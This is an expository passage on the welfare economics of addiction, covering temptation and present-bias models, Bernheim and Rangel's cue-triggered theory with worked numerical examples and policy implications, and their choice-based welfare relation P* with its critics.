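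Gul and Pesendorfer insist that a single preference should describe both what a person does and what is good for her. If their model implies that a smoker would gain from a ban, it also implies that she would choose one for herself, so her choices could prove the model wrong. Gruber and Köszegi have to add their own judgement that a smoker's long-run preferences are the right measure of her welfare.

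Gul and Pesendorfer use a story to show the problem with treating a person as a series of selves. A man throws away his last cigarettes and later visits a friend, who offers him one. When the friend's spouse objects that the man was trying to quit, the friend replies that only his earlier self wanted to quit, and that his present self is the one who came to visit. In Gul and Pesendorfer's own theory, having cigarettes within reach harms the man both before and during the visit, and accepting one shows only that resisting was too hard.

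Gruber and Köszegi have a partial answer. In their model, a small tax makes the smoker better off according to her preferences at every date. Smoking slightly less today makes almost no difference to her by her present preferences, and she gains from smoking less later. The case for a small tax therefore doesn't require favoring her preferences at one date over those at another, although the case for a tax of a dollar a pack does.

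### What could separate the theories

| | Rational addiction | Present bias | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to an expected price rise | Smokes less now | Smokes less now, if the good is addictive enough | Smokes less now |
| Demand for commitment | None | Yes, if she foresees her lapses | Yes |
| Effect of a moderate tax on her welfare | Harmful | Helpful | Harmful |

Demand for commitment counts against the rational theory. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink, and some heroin users take naltrexone, which blocks the high. But a smoker who never seeks commitment might be a rational addict or a naive one.

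Voting could distinguish the temptation theory from present bias. Gul and Pesendorfer predict that smokers will seek commitment but vote against higher cigarette taxes. A present-biased smoker who foresees her lapses should vote for a tax that starts later, because it would restrain her future smoking.

Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023), in *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, tested for naive present bias using a Russian survey that followed smokers from 1994 to 2020. In the rational theory, past and future smoking are equally strongly linked to present smoking, after adjusting for ordinary discounting. Present bias weakens the link to future smoking. Piccoli and Tiezzi could not reject equal links for smokers aged 21 or under or for those aged 30 to 65, and they put the upper limit on the present-bias parameter β at 0.99 for both groups. But the younger group valued the following period 0.54 times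 as much as the current one, compared with 0.97 for the older group.

This is some evidence for the rational theory, and their 2021 study of adult smokers gave the same result. But the survey rounds were about a year apart, and present bias concerns immediate rewards, so a smoker who gives in every evening could look consistent from one year to the next. The test also did not cover smokers who foresee their lapses, the group for whom Gruber and Köszegi calculated their tax.

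Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, object that none of the three theories explains why addicts sometimes describe taking a drug as a mistake even while they are taking it. A present-biased smoker may regret her choice later, and a tempted one may wish the cigarettes had not been there, but in each theory the addict is doing what she most wants to do at that moment, given the options in front of her.

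## Addiction as use triggered by cues

If someone regards a drink as a mistake while drinking it, something besides her preferences must be controlling what she does. Bernheim and Rangel (2004) build a theory of addiction on this idea in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*. Their premises are that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that using a drug makes people sensitive to cues that trigger more mistaken use, and that addicts understand this and try to manage it.

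A cue is anything a person has learned to associate with the drug, such as the smell of smoke or the bar where he used to drink. Most learned associations are useful, because nobody has time to weigh every option. The smell of a barbecue, for example, makes people who have eaten at barbecues hungry and turns their thoughts to food. Bernheim and Rangel think that drugs corrupt this process. After enough use, a cue can fix a person's attention on the drug so firmly that he never considers going without it.

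### One evening in the model

The model has two modes. In the cold mode, a person considers all his options and foresees their consequences, including the risk that he will lapse later. In the hot mode, he takes the drug if he can get it, whatever he would prefer. For a drinker, one evening goes like this:

1. He begins in the cold mode, in an addictive state s, a number that sums up his past drinking.
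2. He chooses how to spend the evening. A party is the most fun but exposes him to many cues. Staying at home exposes him to fewer. Rehabilitation is the least enjoyable and costs money, but he can't get a drink there.
3. Cues put him in the hot mode with probability p, which is higher at the party than at home and tends to rise with his addictive state.
4. If he is in the hot mode, he drinks. If not, he does what he planned.
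5. Drinking moves him up one state for the next evening, and abstaining moves him down one, though never back to the state of someone who has never drunk.

Let u be his enjoyment of the evening, b the pleasure of drinking, δ his patience and V(s) the value to him of starting an evening in state s. If he goes to the party or stays at home, meaning not to drink, the plan is worth

u + p × [b + δV(s + 1)] + (1 − p) × δV(s − 1).

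He compares this with drinking on purpose and with rehabilitation, and picks the best plan. V(s) is the value of that plan.

Suppose the party is worth 10 to him, an evening at home 6, rehabilitation 1 after the fee, and a drink 4. The chance of entering the hot mode is 50% at the party and 20% at home. The table shows what each plan is worth, depending on how much worse off a drink tonight would leave him later. It leaves out δV(s + 1), which is the same for every plan.

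| Later cost of a drink tonight | 3 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party, and drink | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Party, meaning not to drink | 13.5 | 17 | 22 | 32 |
| Home, meaning not to drink | 9.2 | 14.8 | 22.8 | 38.8 |
| Rehabilitation | 4 | 11 | 21 | 41 |

A person whose drinking does more and more damage may go from drinking on purpose to a half-hearted attempt to abstain, then to avoiding cues, and finally to rehabilitation. The later harm from further use can also fall again. Long-term heroin users who have already lost their jobs, friends and health have less left to lose, and some go back to using on purpose, which Bernheim and Rangel call resignation.

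When the cost is 20, the man stays at home but still drinks one evening in five. Each drink is a mistake, because its benefit is 4 and its cost is 20. Without the hot mode, he could have gone to the party and not drunk, which would have been worth 30. His susceptibility to cues makes him worse off by 7.2 an evening, of which 3.2 comes from unwanted drinks and 4 from missing the party. An observer who counted only his drinks would overlook more than half of the harm.

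Bernheim and Rangel's model also accounts for tolerance, the weakening of a drug's effect with repeated use. The pleasure can shrink while use grows, because cues trigger the hot mode more often. This fits addicts who say they are chasing highs they remember but can no longer reach. In Becker and Murphy's theory, by contrast, people become addicted because past use increases what they gain from using again.

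### Why the cold mode sets the standard

Bernheim and Rangel judge the man's welfare by the preferences he acts on in the cold mode. He has the same preferences in both modes, and a drink gives him the same pleasure and does him the same harm, but he compares the pleasure with the harm only in the cold mode. Judging his welfare this way therefore doesn't mean favoring a long-term self over a short-term one. A drink in the hot mode is no evidence of what he prefers, but an evening at home to avoid cues is fairly good evidence.

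This reasoning holds only if craving doesn't change what a drink is worth. Bernheim and Rangel assume this for simplicity and acknowledge that cues may also change tastes. Suppose craving made the man so miserable that a drink was worth 24 to him instead of 4. The drink would then outweigh its later harm of 20, and anyone who judged his choice without counting the craving would wrongly call it a mistake.

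Under this standard, a person's drug use is not a mistake if he would also choose the drug in the cold mode, however addicted he is. Bernheim and Rangel accept that a drug like soma, which keeps people in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* blissfully happy whatever their circumstances, would improve welfare by their criterion. They admit this is controversial.

### Evidence from brains and from quitting

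In experiments published in 1954, Olds and Milner let rats press a lever that stimulated their brains' dopamine system. The rats pressed it 5,000 to 10,000 times in an hour, ignoring food, water and mates. Drugs from alcohol to cocaine also act on the dopamine system. Researchers believed that dopamine produced pleasure and that addicts were pursuing that pleasure.

Later experiments suggested that dopamine has more to do with forecasting rewards. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026) describes the typical pattern. At first, dopamine cells fire when an unexpected reward arrives. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, the cells fire at the cue instead. If the reward then fails to arrive, their firing drops below its normal level. Bernheim and Rangel conjecture that drugs stimulate this system with unnatural strength, causing the brain to learn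 shortcuts that serve the person badly.

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish wanting a drug from liking it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on* defines liking as the experience of pleasure, and wanting as the product of a separate process that makes things attractive to pursue. Rats with damaged dopamine systems still react normally to sweet and bitter tastes, so liking can survive when the wanting process is impaired. The theory holds that this process becomes hypersensitive in addiction. *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) points out that addicts may see a drug as nasty, damaging and worthless and still want it intensely.

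This is good evidence for the second premise, that use sensitises people to cues, but weaker evidence for the first. Bernheim and Rangel treat liking as a guide to what addicts prefer, but people have reasons to choose things they don't enjoy, such as a visit to the dentist. Wanting a drug without liking it doesn't prove that taking it is a mistake.

Heroin use among American soldiers in Vietnam offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Lee Robins found that men who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the war relapsed much less than other young male addicts of the time. Bernheim and Rangel attribute this to the returning soldiers encountering fewer familiar cues at home. But Bergen-Cico, who has written about war and drug use, notes that the heroin in Vietnam was also extremely pure and that the soldiers' emotional state and surroundings were unusual. The comparison therefore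 shows that circumstances matter a great deal, but it can't isolate the effect of cues.

Smokers who stay where they are find it harder to quit. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day trying to quit, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. The US public health agency CDC (2011) later found that a similar share, 68.8%, wanted to quit. Saying you want to quit takes no effort, so the attempts are better evidence. Education made little difference to whether smokers wanted to quit or how often they tried, but educated smokers were far more likely to succeed. That pattern would be odd if smokers simply did what they wanted.

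Walter Mischel's experiments with children give some support to the third premise, that people understand and manage their own susceptibility. A child could have one sweet immediately or two if she waited. Covering the sweet helped children wait. Those under four had no preference about whether it was covered, but those over five chose to have it covered and could partly explain why. Adults who attend Alcoholics Anonymous for years may be doing something similar. Attending keeps the consequences of drinking in their minds, even though they learn nothing new about alcohol.

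### Taxes, subsidies and prohibition

Bernheim and Rangel worked out the policy results below in their 2002 working paper, but their 2004 article reaches different conclusions about taxes and rehabilitation. They considered only effects on users, leaving out black markets, enforcement costs and harm to other people.

A tax can correct a mistake only if it changes what people do while they are making it. In the hot mode, the drinker buys at any price, so the tax doesn't change his behavior once a lapse begins. In the cold mode, he responds to the price, but his decisions were already right. Even if the revenue is refunded, the tax can only distort those decisions, as it would for Becker and Murphy's rational addict.

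The tax also tends to take money from him when he needs it more. He pays it when he lapses, but gets his refund whether he lapses or not. Because he has already spent money on drink that evening, an extra dollar is usually worth more to him then. A subsidy gives him money when he lapses, so it works as a kind of insurance against bad luck with cues. It can therefore be better than leaving the market alone, even though he already drinks too much. The result can reverse if drinking replaces other spending, so that he has less use for money on the evenings he drinks.

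Prohibition raises the price too, which on its own does the same damage as a tax whose revenue is thrown away. But it also makes the drug harder to find, and scarcity works even in the hot mode. Suppose that for one evening the drinker can find alcohol only half the times he tries, with prices and later consequences unchanged:

- If a drink costs him 20 later, the party now leads to a drink 25% of the time, so it is worth 10 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 20 = 26. Home is worth 24.4. He goes to the party and gains 3.2 compared with his evening at home before, although his chance of drinking has risen from 20% to 25%.
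- If a drink costs him only 3 later, he goes to the party to drink and fails to find one half the time. His evening is worth 13.5 instead of 14.

Prohibition can therefore work better than both a tax and an open market if enough people are trying to abstain, but it hurts those who use on purpose. Bernheim and Rangel suggest helping the first group without hurting the second by having licensed sellers supply the drug at cost and letting anyone irrevocably give up in advance the right to buy it on a given date. The man who wants to abstain could give up his right to buy a drink the next evening, go to the party and get the full 30, while anyone who wanted a drink could still buy one.

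In the model, this commitment device lets everyone do as well as they would without the hot mode. In practice, people would sometimes regret cancelling because their mood had changed, and those in the hot mode might buy from someone else. The scheme would work best where sellers could make people take the drug on the premises.

The 2002 results also count against subsidising rehabilitation, because people choose it in the cold mode, when they are already deciding well. Cheaper treatment for the heaviest users can also encourage people to use more at earlier stages, since they have less to fear from getting worse. But this conclusion depends on Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that people in each addictive state pay for their own group's subsidies, which rules out any help from luckier people. If everyone shared the cost, subsidised treatment could work as insurance against becoming badly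 addicted.

The case against taxes depends just as much on the model's assumption that price makes no difference in the hot mode. Bernheim and Rangel expect that a small tax would help if higher prices sufficiently reduced what people bought during cravings, because it would prevent some harmful use while barely disturbing their deliberate choices.

### Do addicts still choose?

According to *Alternative Models of Addiction*, by Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy, theories of addiction were split between moral failure and brain disease for much of the 20th century. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that addicts can keep a good deal of control and still not deserve condemnation. Lewis (2011) describes, but disagrees with, the psychologist Gene Heyman's view that addiction works like other choices in which immediate rewards outweigh long-term gains. On Heyman's view, addicts' problem looks more like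 present bias than like a state in which they have stopped choosing.

Supporters of this view can point to contingency management, a treatment in which patients earn vouchers or prizes when tests show they have not used drugs. In trials, these rewards have helped patients abstain. If cues forced people to use drugs, it is hard to see why a voucher would help.

Bernheim and Rangel's model can explain why vouchers work, because people plan in the cold mode. The man for whom a drink does harm worth 10 later goes to the party meaning not to drink, and lapses half the time. If he is offered a voucher worth 10 for abstaining, he stands to lose 20 by drinking, so he stays at home and his chance of lapsing falls to 20%. The voucher works even though he would ignore it once he was in the hot mode. A better test would offer a reward to someone who was already craving the drug and had it within reach.

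*Rethinking computational models of addiction* calls contingency management and cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, the cornerstones of current care, but reports that such therapies are only modestly effective on average. This doesn't settle the dispute, since the vouchers used in contingency management might often fail either because cravings override them or because the patient values them less than the drug.

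Natural recovery, in which people stop without treatment, is harder for the model to explain. A former addict remains at risk of relapse as long as cues have any chance of triggering the hot mode, and Alcoholics Anonymous teaches much the same about alcoholics. Yet many people do stop. According to CDC's *Cigarette Smoking Among Adults*, among Americans who had ever smoked, the share who had quit by 2000 ranged from 33.6% of those with a GED (a school-equivalency certificate) to 74.4% of those with a graduate degree. These figures include people who had help, but they show that people who fail to quit in one year can still quit later. If 4.7% of smokers quit permanently each year, 62% would have quit after 20 years.

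*Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* extends Bernheim and Rangel's model to explain this. In the extended model, as people grow older, their past experiences and the consequences they expect make using less rewarding and give them more control over their impulses, so cues trigger fewer mistakes. The hot mode remains, but it depends partly on what people think about the drug, which brings the model closer to the view that addicts choose.

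Holton and Berridge also take a middle position. A person weighs an ordinary desire, such as the desire to see the Pyramids, against other desires. They argue that an addictive desire works more like an intention, which leads fairly directly to action unless something stops it. Lewis likewise thinks that disease versus free choice is a false dichotomy, because brain research can explain how addicts come to choose impulsively. He notes that dopamine-driven craving peaks when the drug becomes available.

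Cues seem to create a strong urge to use that people can sometimes resist, rather than removing all choice. This explains why rewards help, and why reminding addicts of dangers they already know about makes them less likely to use. It also makes it harder to say which uses are mistakes, since some people may still be weighing their options during a craving.

Zhu doubts that behaviour can distinguish the theories for teenagers who take up smoking. A rational addict and one driven by cues could start in the same way, respond alike to expected price changes and express the same wish to stop. Adults provide more evidence. A rational addict would prefer a clinic that kept the drug available on request, because he could always decline it, whereas someone who fears the hot mode has reason to want the drug out of reach. Entering a clinic is still an imperfect sign of wanting to quit, because some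 heroin users go only to lower their tolerance and recover the high.

Brain measurements could in principle help distinguish the two theories, which imply different dopamine signals behind the same purchases. Zhu finds that the existing studies of adolescents are not good enough to do this. The British government used no such measurements to justify its Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales by date of birth and lets adults who can already buy tobacco continue to do so. It relied on expected health gains, and in an earlier paper it said that addiction had taken away smokers' choices. Better scans might show that a cue set off a particular purchase, but Zhu argues that they still couldn't determine whether to disregard that purchase when judging what is good for the smoker.

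## Ranking options when a person's choices conflict

An analyst who can't tell which of a smoker's purchases to disregard can start by keeping all her choices and asking what they support together. Bernheim and Rangel built a general method on this idea. It treats choice itself as the standard of welfare, so it doesn't require an explanation of why her choices conflict, but it leaves some pairs of options unranked.

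### Options and conditions

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a generalised choice situation (X, d), where X is the set of options open to the person and d is the ancillary condition, such as the default or the time of choosing. When the American company changed its retirement plan, new employees could still save at the same rates as before, so X stayed the same, but d changed from having to sign up to having to opt out. The analyst must also choose the welfare-relevant domain, which is the set of choice situations he will accept as guidance. He can include all of them or leave out any he has reason to suspect.

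The results depend heavily on which features of a decision the analyst counts as part of the options (X) and which as part of the circumstances (d). For example, the analyst could treat "saving 3% by default" and "saving 3% after filling in a form" as different options. If the analyst did this with every feature of every decision, no one's choices would ever conflict, because no option would appear twice. But the analyst could then infer nothing from a person's choice about any other decision.

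Bernheim and Rangel suggest a test for distinguishing features of the options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the act of choosing. In the test, a planner has to choose on a person's behalf and wants to give her what she would choose herself. If the choice is between a red car and a green one, the planner can ask which she would pick. The cars are the same colours whoever chooses, so colour is a feature of the options. But the planner can't give her "a car that she chose on Tuesday", because she is no longer the one choosing, so having chosen the car on Tuesday is an ancillary condition.

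The difference between an ancillary condition and something the planner should take into account can be small, as with the office workers who picked snacks a week ahead. Whether a worker will be hungry when the snack arrives doesn't depend on who orders it, so the planner should take that hunger into account. His hunger while ordering is an ancillary condition, because it matters only if he does the ordering.

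### The unambiguous choice relation

For two options x and y, x P* y means that, within the welfare-relevant domain, the person never chooses y when x is available. She doesn't have to choose x every time, since she may prefer some other option to both. Bernheim and Rangel call P* the unambiguous choice relation.

They illustrate it with four choices among options a, b and c, say an apple, a banana and some cherries. The example has no ancillary conditions.

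| Available | She chooses |
|---|---|
| Apple, banana | Apple |
| Banana, cherries | Banana |
| Apple, cherries | Cherries |
| Apple, banana, cherries | Apple |

She never takes the banana when there is an apple, so the apple ranks above the banana. She never takes the cherries when there is a banana, so the banana ranks above the cherries. But she takes the cherries over the apple in one case and the apple over the cherries in another, so P* doesn't rank those two and is therefore not transitive.

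P* can never form a cycle, though. If it ranked the apple above the banana, the banana above the cherries and the cherries above the apple, then whichever she took when offered all three, she would be passing over something ranked above it. The definition of P* rules that out, and she has to take one of them, so P* cannot rank them this way. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

The proof requires the domain to include a choice from all three fruits. Without the last row of the table, the other rows would produce the cycle that the proof rules out. Salant and Rubinstein independently defined a similar relation that uses only choices between pairs, so it would produce a cycle here whatever she chose from all three.

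Because P* has no cycles, any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option in the set ranks above. Bernheim and Rangel call such an option a welfare optimum. Among the three fruits, only the apple qualifies. If the set contains just the apple and the cherries, both qualify, even though she always takes the cherries from that pair.

Under P*, an option can be optimal in a set from which a person never chooses it, which may seem odd. Bernheim and Rangel defend this with an example loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A shopper, who can always take nothing, takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavours. Taking nothing may be best for her in that case, since she chose it, or strawberry may still be best and thirty flavours were too many to think about. Her choices fit both judgements, so P*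 leaves strawberry and taking nothing unranked, and both count as optimal among the thirty.

### Why this relation and no other

In a later defence of the method, Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, sets out three requirements for a welfare ranking:

- It has no circles.
- If a person never chooses y when x is available, x ranks above y.
- If she chooses an option somewhere in the welfare-relevant domain, no other option available to her in that situation ranks above it.

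P* is the only relation that meets all three requirements. The second requires the ranking to include everything in P*, and the third prevents it from including anything more. If the ranking placed x above y when P* did not, it would contradict her choice of y in some situation where x was available.

This is also why Bernheim and Rangel describe P* as the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice. Other criteria also never overrule choice, including one that ranks nothing at all, but they rank fewer pairs of options. This holds only for choices inside the welfare-relevant domain. If the analyst has excluded a choice, P* may well rank something above what the person picked.

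When choices within the domain satisfy the standard axioms, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that when choices nearly satisfy the axioms, P* is close to the ordinary ranking. An economist can therefore adopt P* before anyone knows how inconsistent people are, because if the inconsistencies are small, its results will barely differ from the usual ones.

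Critics can accept the uniqueness proof and still reject the requirements. The supermarket customer who walked down only the first aisle prefers muesli to cornflakes, but the second requirement ranks cornflakes higher unless the analyst has already excluded the choices she made without seeing the muesli.

### The evening with the phone

The man who plans to go to bed and then scrolls chooses between the same two options twice. A day ahead he chooses bed, and in the evening he chooses scrolling. By the planner test, the time of choosing is an ancillary condition. If both choices are in the domain, he has chosen each option when the other was available, so P* ranks neither above the other.

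Bernheim and Rangel consider the arguments for trusting only one of the man's two choices. Someone might trust the choice made a day ahead, because temptation can't distort it that early. Someone else might trust the choice made at the time, because people think about a pleasure too abstractly to appreciate it properly until it is in front of them. Asking the man which choice he would rather live by doesn't settle the question, because he has to answer before the evening comes and so is again choosing in advance.

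P* also leaves the options unranked for the man with projection bias, who made the same choices but was better off scrolling. Using P* therefore avoids the mistake of judging scrolling bad for him, but it gives no way to identify the man whom scrolling harms.

Rankings disappear faster when the consequences are further away. Suppose a present-biased woman gives everything after today a weight of 0.95 (β = 0.95, δ = 1). She can have a pleasure worth 1 today or one worth 4 in 30 days. If she has to commit today, she chooses to wait, because 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, which is more than 1.

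Now suppose that on any day along the way she can cash in early, for slightly more than 95% of what she would get by waiting one more day. On the day before the full reward is due, she will cash in. Knowing this, she will cash in a day earlier, and so on back to tomorrow, when she will settle for about 4 × 0.95²⁹ = 0.90. She foresees this today, and 0.90 tomorrow is worth only 0.86 to her now, so she takes the 1. She has chosen each reward over the other, and again P* can't rank them.

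Bernheim and Rangel prove that, for this kind of chooser, if the domain includes every way of arranging the decision in stages, a later reward ranks above an earlier one only if it would still be larger after shrinking by 5% for each day of delay. A reward 30 days away would have to be larger than 4.66 to rank above a reward of 1 today, and one a year away would have to be more than 100 million times as large as today's. They acknowledge that P* may therefore help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement saving, unless the analyst narrows the domain.

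### Putting a range on welfare

Economists often measure a change by its compensating variation, the payment that would leave a person exactly as well off as before. When a person's choices depend on the frame, this measure is a range rather than the single figure that consistent choices would give.

Bernheim gives the example of a man with two tickets to a college football game. The lowest price at which he would sell them varies with the frame, but is never below $50 or above $60. If the university cancels his tickets and pays him more than $60 in compensation, P* ranks his new position above his old one, because he would choose the money over the tickets in every frame. If it pays less than $50, he is worse off, because he would choose the tickets in every frame. Between $50 and $60, his choice depends on the frame, so P* does not rank the two positions. Giving tickets to people like him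 would therefore be worthwhile at a cost of $45 each and wasteful at $65, but at $55 an analyst could not tell whether it was worthwhile.

The calculation is simple if people choose as if they were maximising money plus U(x, f), where x is what they get apart from money and f is the frame. The value of moving from x₀ to x₁ then lies between

the smallest value of U(x₁, f) − U(x₀, f) in any frame and the largest value of U(x₁, f) − U(x₀, f) in any frame.

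A frame matters to the extent that it changes the difference in value between the two options. Suppose an advertisement raises what the man would pay for front seats from $50 to $60, and for back seats from $30 to $40. An upgrade from back to front is still worth $20 to him.

If a policy changes only the frame, the range always includes zero. Suppose an employer changes the default and a worker saves 3% of her pay instead of nothing. She had both options before and after, and chose a different one each time, so P* can't rank them. To conclude that the new default helped her, an analyst needs a reason to trust one of her choices more than the other.

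### Too little guidance for addicts

The most obvious complaint about P* is that it doesn't rank options in the cases where people most need a ranking. A smoker who buys cigarettes in the morning, then at night arranges for someone to keep them from her the next day, has chosen both to smoke and not to smoke. If both choices are in the domain, P* doesn't determine whether she would be better off without the cigarettes.

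Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, point out that more data can't resolve these conflicts. A new observation can remove a ranking from P*, but it can never add one where two earlier choices conflict. A researcher who watched someone under enough strange conditions might be left with no rankings at all. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, describes the same limit in a criterion that trusts only choices that stay constant across contexts. An observer can't use it to determine which of two snacks is better for a woman whose choice between them varies.

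One of Bernheim and Rangel's theorems shows how easily an outcome can pass a welfare test based on P*. A standard result in economics is that a perfectly competitive market leaves no way of making everyone better off at once. They prove a version that holds however inconsistent consumers are, provided that every choice counts and firms maximise profits. A competitive cigarette market would pass this test (leaving aside harm to non-smokers) even if every smoker had tried to quit. An outcome fails only if everyone would unambiguously choose the same alternative over it, and people whose choices conflict seldom choose anything unambiguously.

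Bernheim replies that when a person's choices conflict, it is honest to give an unclear answer about how the options rank. An analyst who wants a clearer answer should look for evidence that some of the choices were based on a misunderstanding, and exclude those.

He also argues that there may be little ambiguity about a policy even when there is a lot about what is best for each individual. With Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov, he studied defaults in American 401(k) plans. Workers behaved as if switching away from the default were extremely costly, but most explanations of that behaviour imply that the apparent cost would be tiny in some other frame. The analyst's choice of frame still mattered surprisingly little, because only workers who switch bear the cost, and those who switched were mostly the ones who behaved as if it were low.

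Suppose, for example, that nine in ten workers act as if switching from the default would cost them $2,000, and so keep it. The tenth acts as if switching would cost $50, and switches. The average apparent cost is $1,805, but the only cost anyone bears is the tenth worker's $50. Average welfare therefore differs by only $5 depending on whether the analyst counts that cost in full or ignores it.

This is a good answer for retirement plans but not for addiction, where the disputed choices are the ones that determine whether a policy helps. A cigarette tax hurts a present-biased smoker if the analyst goes by what she chooses at the counter, but it may help her if he goes by what she chooses for next year.

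### Who decides what counts as a condition?

Bernheim describes a man ordering lunch for a meeting a week away. He might pick a salad if he orders at one o'clock, just after eating, but a sandwich if he orders at four, when he is hungry. If he cares only about the food, his choices conflict. But he may also care about what he orders and when. In that case, the same sandwich ordered at one and at four counts as two different options, and his choices are consistent.

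Bernheim leaves the act of choosing out of the options, largely because including it would make a person's choices useless to anyone choosing for him. A planner ordering for a man can ask whether he prefers sandwiches or salads, but she can't give him a sandwich that he ordered himself. This reason is practical and doesn't show that people are indifferent to the act of choosing. Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, argue that frames do matter for welfare, even though a person can't control them at the moment of choosing.

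The man who splits a prize to avoid feeling guilty always chooses the equal split, so P* ranks it above keeping everything, and a planner acting for him would impose it. Yet he might have been delighted to be forced to take all the money. The test treats his responsibility for the choice as only a condition, because it disappears when the planner takes over, even though it is the whole reason he chose the equal split.

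Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line in different places. They reply that P* works wherever the line falls, and that two analysts who reach different conclusions can at least trace the disagreement to its source. Bernheim adds that analysts can ask people what they care about. He distrusts surveys that ask people how happy they are, but finding out whether the man minds who orders his lunch is much easier than measuring how much he minds. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that analysts must make part of the welfare judgement before any theorem applies.

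### What a model of the choice can add

Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, contrast a "model-less" approach to welfare with one that starts from a theory of how people choose. They argue for using a theory but acknowledge that doing so has its own problems. Ferreira borrows their phrase to say that an analyst needs a "way to disrespect choice" when choices conflict.

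Rubinstein and Salant show how much a theory can recover about a person's preferences. In a concrete version of their example, a man orders lunch from a website that lists a bagel, falafel and sushi in alphabetical order, though some days one of them is missing. On Mondays he orders sushi if it's available, and otherwise a bagel. On Fridays he orders a bagel if it's available, and otherwise sushi. P* ranks both sushi and the bagel above falafel but doesn't rank them against each other.

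Now suppose that he satisfices, taking the first dish on the list that is good enough, or going back for the best one if none is. His standards may differ from day to day, but his tastes don't. His real ranking then follows from Monday's orders:

- Offered all three dishes, he reads past the bagel and ends up with sushi. If the bagel had been good enough, he would have stopped there. So either only the sushi met his standard, or nothing did and the sushi was the best of the three. In both cases he likes sushi more than bagels.
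- Offered only a bagel and falafel, he takes the bagel, which he has already shown isn't good enough on a Monday. So the falafel can't be good enough either, and he took the bagel because he likes it more.

On Fridays his standards are lower and the bagel comes first, so he takes it. His choices can also rule out some theories, such as that he satisfices but can't go back to a dish he passed over. He would then have to take the last dish whenever nothing was good enough, so he would have ended up with the falafel on a Monday without sushi.

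A theory can even reverse a ranking on which all the data agree. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, here given place names, a woman ranks four cities twice, first as Cairo, Berlin, Athens, Delhi and later as Delhi, Berlin, Athens, Cairo. Berlin is above Athens both times. But suppose that whenever she mistakenly reverses two cities, she also reverses everything between them in her real ranking. If her real ranking is Cairo, Athens, Berlin, Delhi, her first answer swapped the middle two and her second reversed the whole list. The only other real ranking that fits is Delhi, Athens, Berlin, Cairo, which also puts Athens above Berlin.

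That theory of mistakes is rather contrived, and Rubinstein and Salant offer no evidence that anyone errs in this way. But the example proves that a person's answers can agree across frames without matching her real ranking, if the same process distorts them all.

But rival theories can fit the same choices. Suppose the lunch website runs a banner for sushi on Mondays, and the man clicks on it whenever it appears. His orders would be the same, but Friday's would now be the ones that reflect his tastes, so he would prefer bagels to sushi.

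Even agreeing on a theory of how people choose may not be enough to rank their options. Bernheim imagines economists who all accept that people choose the option with the highest value of s among those whose value of u exceeds some threshold. One thinks u measures how good an option is and s how noticeable it is, so people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. Another thinks the reverse, so people take the best option among those they notice. A third thinks people care about both s and u and struggle to reconcile them. The three views predict identical choices, but they have different implications for which choices are good for people.

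Bernheim would use a theory of choice wherever evidence supports both the theory and its interpretation of welfare, but he thinks such evidence is rare. Rubinstein and Salant had made an earlier argument about people who choose from lists. Bernheim replies that they applied P* without first excluding the choices that are distorted according to their own theory.

Suppose eye-tracking showed that on Fridays the man ordering lunch never looks past the bagel. The analyst could then drop his Friday orders, since he placed them without seeing the sushi. Monday's orders would remain, and P* would rank sushi above the bagel, as the satisficing theory does. The analyst would need to establish only that the man hadn't seen the sushi, not why he stopped reading.

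## Deciding which choices count as mistakes

After the analyst dropped the man's Friday lunch orders, P* could rank sushi above the bagel. Dropping choices can help with any conflict, because P* ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Dropping a choice removes a possible exception, so it can add rankings to P* but never remove any.

Which option P* ranks higher depends on which choices the analyst drops. The smoker buys cigarettes in the morning and at night asks someone to keep them from her. If he drops the morning purchases, P* ranks going without above smoking, and if he drops the requests at night, the ranking reverses. He can't drop both, because no remaining choice would favor either option, and P* would rank each above the other by default. The theorems about P* don't determine which choices to keep, so he needs some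 other basis for deciding.

### Choices based on bad information

Bernheim and Rangel would drop a choice if the person misunderstood what she was choosing between. She may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact, wrongly predicted the consequences or learned too little from experience. The analyst can use evidence other than choices to show that she misunderstood. Suppose a man picks one option when someone describes both aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or an eye doctor finds that he is blind, the choice he made after the spoken description is the better guide to what he wants.

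They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect setting that contradicts the person's choices in sound settings. Their example is American visitors to Britain, many of whom are injured or killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, when the traffic comes from the right. When these visitors notice the traffic, they wait for it, so stepping out was a mistake and doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. They were wrong about their options, but stepping out was sensible given what they believed.

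Bernheim and Rangel treat cue-driven drug use in the same way. In their theory of addiction, addicts misprocess information when they choose near cues for the drug, so the analyst should disregard those choices and rely on ones made away from the cues, such as advance commitments.

The addict is a harder case than the pedestrian. The pedestrian has a false belief, which the analyst could discover by asking him which way the traffic is coming. An addict may know exactly what the drug will do to him, and even think it worthless, and still take it, so it is odd to say that he misunderstood his options. Bernheim and Rangel also mention impairments that prevent people from doing what they want to do, which describes the hot mode better. But then the analyst has to show that the addict couldn't act on his own wishes, and people who think addicts still choose deny this.

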